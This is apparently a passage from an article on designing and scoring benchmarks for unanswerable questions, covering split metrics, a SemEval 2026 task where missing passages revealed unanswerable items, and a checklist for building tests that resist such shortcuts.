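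Their own method avoided this collapse. On AIME, a maths contest, training with c = 0.8 instead of c = 0 cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 points. The success rate was then at most 17.8%, so the average reward was at most 0.76, less than the 0.80 for always abstaining (own calculations). Most users would still prefer a model that solves some problems to one that solves none, which suggests that 0.8 overvalues abstaining for them. Arora and colleagues report success, fallback and error rates separately, so readers can apply their own weights.

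### How recent tests report abstention

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) also keeps its scores separate. It tests 27 models on 700 answerable questions about the game Minecraft and 300 unanswerable ones about features added after the period covered by the documents the models were given. It reports how often a model admits that it lacks the answer to an unanswerable question, how often it attempts an answerable one, and how accurate its answers are.

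The attempt rate on answerable questions shows whether a model has learned to recognise missing answers or simply to abstain more. With five retrieved passages, Trust-Align 3B, which was trained to abstain, declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for its base model. But Trust-Align attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Retrieval, by contrast, raised both the abstention rate on unanswerable questions and the attempt rate on answerable ones in 33 of 40 combinations of model and settings. Simply abstaining more could not have raised the attempt rate.

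They also found that letting models request more passages lowered correct abstention from 56.4% to 46.4% on average and raised answer accuracy from 68.5% to 69.3%. A single total could have hidden the drop in abstention, because plain accuracy on the whole test would have fallen by only about 2.4 points, and would have risen if fewer than about 7% of the questions had been unanswerable (own calculations).

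E also depends on what counts as abstaining. When asked about copper horse armor, which was new to the game, one model replied that no such item existed, so it would give zero protection. Thakur and colleagues don't count this as a correct abstention, because its claim that the item didn't exist was unfounded. Under a more lenient rule, their findings on retrieval held, but those on step-by-step reasoning and release date changed.

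AbstentionBench uses recall for abstention, which is the same as E, as its main score. Kirichenko and colleagues chose it because the models they tested seldom abstained when they shouldn't, and they also measure precision, F1 and the accuracy of the answers. The choice is reasonable for models that answer too much, but a developer who trained a model only to raise recall could get a perfect score by making it always abstain.

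Their scores also depend on a judge, Llama 3.1 8B, which judged 88% of a sample of responses correctly. If it were equally accurate on abstentions and answers, a true ten-point difference between two models would shrink to 7.6 points, according to Collot and colleagues' formula (own calculation).

A study of privacy policies shows how much a split score can reveal. Zhao, Melnychuk and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-enabled semantic-centric framework to consume privacy policies*, had models extract details from policies line by line, and most lines contained nothing to extract. They report F1 for empty lines, for non-empty lines and overall. In the task of finding what a company does with data, two now old models tied at 0.82 overall:

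| System | F1, empty lines | F1, non-empty lines | F1, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.82 |

The published scores imply that about 84% of the lines for this task were empty. A file of blanks would therefore have scored about 0.84, above all seven systems in the study (own calculations). All five models without fine-tuning scored 0.00 on the non-empty lines, perhaps partly because they didn't follow the required output format.

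The study takes the high scores on empty lines as a sign that the models are unlikely to invent details. This is a fair conclusion for models that also do well on non-empty lines, such as the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, which scored 0.97 on empty lines and 0.72 on non-empty ones at finding mentions of data types. The 0.98 that o1 scored on empty lines is weak evidence, because it could come entirely from returning nothing.

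## Writing empty items that cannot be spotted by a shortcut

Rebalancing a test or changing how it is scored removes the reward for replying "none" to everything, but neither helps if the empty items look different from the answerable ones. For example, if every empty item were shorter than ten words and every answerable item were ten words or longer, a program could get an E of 1 by counting words and still try to answer every answerable item.

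### An empty passage that gave the answer away

Something very similar happened in 2026 at SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing contests. Task 8, organised by IBM researchers, tested systems that answer questions from documents over several turns of conversation. In one part, entrants received the conversation and a set of reference passages, and had to answer the user's last question from those passages. According to IBM's *MTRAGEval*, the contest's web page, entrants would not see the labels marking questions as answerable or unanswerable.

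Systems could tell which questions in *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) were unanswerable from the lack of reference passages. *MTRAG-UN* counts a question as unanswerable if the annotator found no relevant passages for it, so there are none to supply. All 97 unanswerable questions in the evaluation set of 507 came without passages.

The winning system used this, as *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) describes. It chose among the replies of seven models, but returned the fixed sentence "I don't have an answer" whenever the passages were missing. That rule got a perfect 1.00 on the 97 questions and supplied about 0.23 of the team's overall score of 0.78.

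Models without the rule did much worse on the same questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained on 79.4% of them and Qwen2.5-32B on 23.7%, so Qwen usually invented an answer even though it had nothing to read. By our own calculations, the team's total would have been about 0.74 with Haiku's replies on these questions and about 0.60 with Qwen's, which is below the 0.64 scored by the organisers' strongest baseline.

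Bondarenko and colleagues reject the idea that the shortcut explains most of their result, because their system also led on the answerable questions alone. But it beat the best of their own models there by only 0.785 to 0.782, and this comparison doesn't show how they would have ranked against other teams without the rule. *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) attributes its team's results in the two generation tasks, 23rd of 26 and 20th of 29, mainly to having no method for unanswerable questions. In the task with reference passages, a one-line check would have been enough to handle those questions.

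The leak may also explain some of the improvement in the organisers' results. Rosenthal and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-OSS models now often reply that they don't know, whereas no model in their earlier study handled unanswerable questions well. They measured this with reference passages, so the models may have used the missing passages as a cue.

Bondarenko and colleagues recommend pairing unanswerable questions with distractor passages, which are related to the question but don't answer it. This would also be more realistic, because a search tool nearly always returns something. Rosenthal and colleagues' benchmark already has a second setting that supplies the top five search results, so a model can't identify unanswerable questions by an empty passage list.

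### Hand-written questions and automatic ones

Test makers already knew about such shortcuts in 2018, when Rajpurkar and colleagues set two requirements for unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. Each question had to be relevant to its paragraph, since otherwise a program could detect it by counting shared words. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, if the question asks which company someone founded in 1992, the paragraph should mention some company, or a program could abstain because it finds no company name.

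"Know What You Don't Know" compares hand-written unanswerable questions with two kinds made automatically. One method paired a real question with another paragraph from the same article that shared many words with the question. The other edited a real question by rule, swapping a name or number for a similar one, or a word for its opposite. The best system, trained separately for each kind, had an F1 of 67.6 with the hand-written questions, 83.0 with the re-paired ones and 89.6 with the edited ones.

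All three tests used the same answerable questions, which made up about half of each test. If the system did equally well on these each time, its accuracy on the unanswerable half was about 31 points lower with hand-written questions than with re-paired ones, and 44 points lower than with edited ones (own calculation). The true gaps may be smaller, because a system that can easily detect empty items also withholds fewer real answers. The planted wrong answers worked as intended, since about half of the answers that people and systems wrongly gave to unanswerable questions matched the planted one exactly.

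*A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC* later found that many of the hand-written questions were easy to detect because they jumbled names from the passage, rested on false premises or had other faults. The makers of Natural Questions also thought that detecting them should be trivial.

Even so, hand-written questions seem to teach a model more than random pairings do. In *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024) trained T5, an old model, on answerable questions and on questions paired with random passages. The model then abstained on 98.0% of new random pairs, but on only 1.1% of pairs where the passage was relevant to the question without answering it. It had apparently learned to detect a change of topic. Adding SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions to the training data raised the abstention rate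 on the relevant passages from 1.1% to 99.9%.

That near-perfect figure needs some caution because Abdumalikov and colleagues report abstention only for unanswerable items, where a model that always abstained would score 100%. The model may also have learned another shortcut. All its answerable training examples came from Natural Questions, while the new unanswerable ones came from SQuAD and the test passages came from ChatGPT. A model that abstained whenever a passage didn't look like one from Natural Questions would have scored very well.

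Other evidence also suggests that detectors learn the quirks of one dataset. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025), a classifier trained to recognise unanswerable questions performed an average of 30.2% worse on datasets it had not seen. Some of that drop may have occurred because questions in different datasets lack answers for different reasons, but a detector that had learned to check for missing support should have lost less.

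### Building both kinds of item from the same material

The most thorough protection is to make empty and answerable items from the same text. *WorldSense* (Benchekroun, Dervishi and colleagues, 2023) does this with short, computer-generated descriptions of things in order, such as people by height. In one type of problem, the model must decide whether the description contains enough information to compare two of the things described.

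A made-up example shows how it works. The starting description is complete:

- Ann is shorter than Ben.
- Ben is shorter than Cleo.
- Cleo is shorter than Dan.

The program picks one statement and replaces one of its names with a neighbour in the order. "Ben is shorter than Cleo" might become "Ann is shorter than Cleo". The text stays the same length and still mentions all four people, but readers can no longer tell whether Ben is shorter than Cleo. They can still work out that Ann is shorter than Dan.

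Each description comes with three matched questions, one for each possible answer: the stated order is right, the opposite order is right, or it is impossible to decide. The description alone therefore gives no clue to the answer. Benchekroun and colleagues also made the answers statistically independent of the questions' wording, so a system that sees only the question does no better than chance. They score the decision with balanced accuracy, so always replying "impossible to decide" gets 50%.

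For comparison, they included an easy version in which the undecidable question mentions someone who isn't in the description, such as Alfred. A program can detect these questions by checking whether the name appears in the description. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, strongly tended to treat the normal undecidable questions as decidable, but did so much less in the easy version. A test with only these easy questions would have hidden that weakness.

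A model can still learn a narrow type of problem when the test uses matched sets. After training on a million similar examples, a Llama 2 model scored 77.4% on the whole test, while the ordinary chat version scored 56.2%. The gain carried over to new names and longer lists, but not to arrangements other than a line or to general reasoning tests.

With natural text, the equivalent is to delete the sentence that contains the answer and keep the related sentences. The deletion can itself become a clue if only the empty items have shorter passages or pronouns that refer to nothing. Deleting an irrelevant sentence from each matching answerable item would keep the lengths similar. Someone also has to check that the answer doesn't appear elsewhere in the passage.

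#### Scenarios that lead the search astray

DeclineCraft, the Minecraft test from the previous section, makes abstaining harder by opening each question with a scenario of under 30 words about something a player is doing. A model wrote these scenarios from the older wiki pages. In the question about copper horse armor, the player is riding across the plains and about to jump a fence, so the search tool finds pages about horses and about leather, iron, gold and diamond armor, but nothing about copper.

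Thakur and colleagues removed the scenarios and tested ten models again. The rate of correct abstention rose for every model, from an average of 50.9% to 57.4%. The models attempted almost as many answerable questions as before, so they had not simply become more cautious. A test that used the questions without scenarios would have made the models look better at recognising missing knowledge.

The experiment removed the scenario from both the search tool's input and the model's, so it can't separate the two effects. The search tool probably matters, since with the scenarios in place it retrieved at least one of the pages behind the scenario for 71.3% of the unanswerable questions. Those pages were on topic but didn't contain the missing fact.

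Thakur and colleagues wrote both kinds of question with the same procedure. They rejected any question that contained a month, a year, or a word such as "new" or "recently", because these could reveal that it was about a later addition to the game. They didn't show this list to the model that wrote the questions, because showing it in a pilot had made the wording stiffer and the two kinds easier to tell apart.

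### When "none", "zero" and "not answerable" compete

An empty item also needs an answer key that accepts the right kind of empty reply. MMLongBench-Doc, a test with 1,082 questions about long PDF documents, includes some that are deliberately unanswerable. Zhang (2026), in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, found that the original test used two conventions for things a document doesn't show. Of its 287 questions that begin with "how many", 14 had the answer 0 and 56 had "Not answerable".

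Some of these questions were nearly identical in form. For one brochure, the key gave zero for the number of dogs and cats on one page, but "Not answerable" for the number of people wearing sunglasses on another page. A model can't tell from the document which reply the key counts as correct. Across the 70 questions, declining every time would score 80% and replying "0" every time would score 20% (own calculation), so a model that declines by habit has an advantage.

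Zhang reviewed all 208 items whose answer key was "Not answerable" and changed 14 of them to also accept "none" or 0. An item qualified if the place to look exists and the thing asked about is verifiably absent from it. The table gives one example that qualifies and four kinds of case that don't.

| What is missing | Example | Accept "none" or 0? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the thing asked about | A bicycle in a street photograph that shows three cars and a truck | Yes |
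| The place to look | "Figure 10" in a paper that has no such figure | No |
| The subject itself | A microwave in a dishwasher manual | No |
| A limit to what could count | Icons that do *not* appear in the status bar | No |
| Only part of the answer | Two more companies with a phone number, when the document has one | No |

The condition seems sensible, because "there are no bicycles" is a correct description of the photograph, while "there are no bars in Figure 10" implies that the figure exists. But it can be hard to apply. One key seemed to need widening through two rounds of review, until an automatic count found that the item had one possible answer. Zhang therefore recommends running such a check before widening any key, because a key widened by mistake would keep accepting a wrong answer and the scores would not show the mistake.

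### How a missed answer rewards silence

A more damaging error is to label an item empty when the source does contain an answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 SQuAD 2.0 questions labelled unanswerable and found that 7 had an answer. In MMLongBench-Doc, Zhang found answers to 14 questions labelled "Not answerable", separate from the 14 widened keys. That is about 6% of the original unanswerable questions (own calculation). The true rate may be higher, because Zhang mainly checked questions where one system's confident answer had been marked wrong.

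Let m be the share of supposedly empty items that really have an answer, and s how often a system leaves those items blank. If E is its accuracy on the truly empty items, the test reports

**measured E = (1 − m)·E + m·s**

With m at 7%, a perfect system would find every hidden answer and get 93%. The always-empty baseline would get 100%.

The error can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two systems both have an E of 0.9 on the truly empty items. The better reader finds the answer to 80% of the mislabelled items, and the weaker reader finds 20%. Their measured scores would be 85.1% and 89.3%, so the weaker reader would lead by about four points (own calculation). Zhang likewise argues that errors in answer keys of any kind lower strong systems' scores the most and, to an outside observer, look like a limit of the models.

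Adding distractor passages to the SemEval test would make this risk more serious. The test treats a question as unanswerable when annotators found nothing relevant, but Bondarenko and colleagues warn that the annotators' search tools may miss scattered or paraphrased information. When the question comes with no passages, a missed answer can't appear in the input, but passages added from the same collection might contain it.

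A good guess can cause a similar dispute. Without any retrieved text, GPT-OSS 120B scored 19.8% for accuracy on DeclineCraft's unanswerable questions, although its training data predates the facts. Thakur and colleagues think it guessed from older rules of the game, for example by assuming that a copper tool works like an iron one. They deliberately kept such questions and count abstaining as correct, because the model could not have known that the old rule still applied. That is reasonable for a test of whether a model recognises missing knowledge, but some of the replies marked wrong would have helped the player.

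### A checklist for a new test

1. Train a simple classifier to tell empty items from answerable ones using only surface features, such as length, vocabulary and the number of passages. Thakur and colleagues did this with the words of their questions and measured the result by AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random empty item above a random answerable one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Theirs was 0.80 on the full text, because unanswerable questions name newer items in the game, and 0.57 without words from the titles of wiki pages. A remaining difference like that may be unavoidable if it is part of the subject. The classifier should look at each part of an item separately, since one that read only the questions would have missed the SemEval leak.

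2. Have a second annotator look for an answer to every empty item without knowing what the first one decided. Both will tend to miss the same hard answers, so it also helps to have a person check any confident answers that strong models give to empty items. The answerable items need a check as well. Thakur and colleagues had a separate model confirm that the older pages contained the answer to each answerable question and didn't contain the answer to each unanswerable one. They then reviewed the unanswerable questions by hand and removed 21 malformed ones.

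3. Write a matching answerable item for each empty item, with the same topic, format and length, and publish how often a model gets both right. A model that always replies "none" gets no pairs right, and neither does one that always answers. If a model replies "none" at random with probability q and otherwise answers correctly, it gets q(1 − q) of the pairs right, which is never more than 25%.

4. Publish the floor, along with the score of a program that replies "none" whenever the best surface clue suggests an empty item. For the SemEval questions, the always-empty baseline and a check for missing passages both get 1.00 on the 97 empty items, but only the check leaves a system free to answer all the others.
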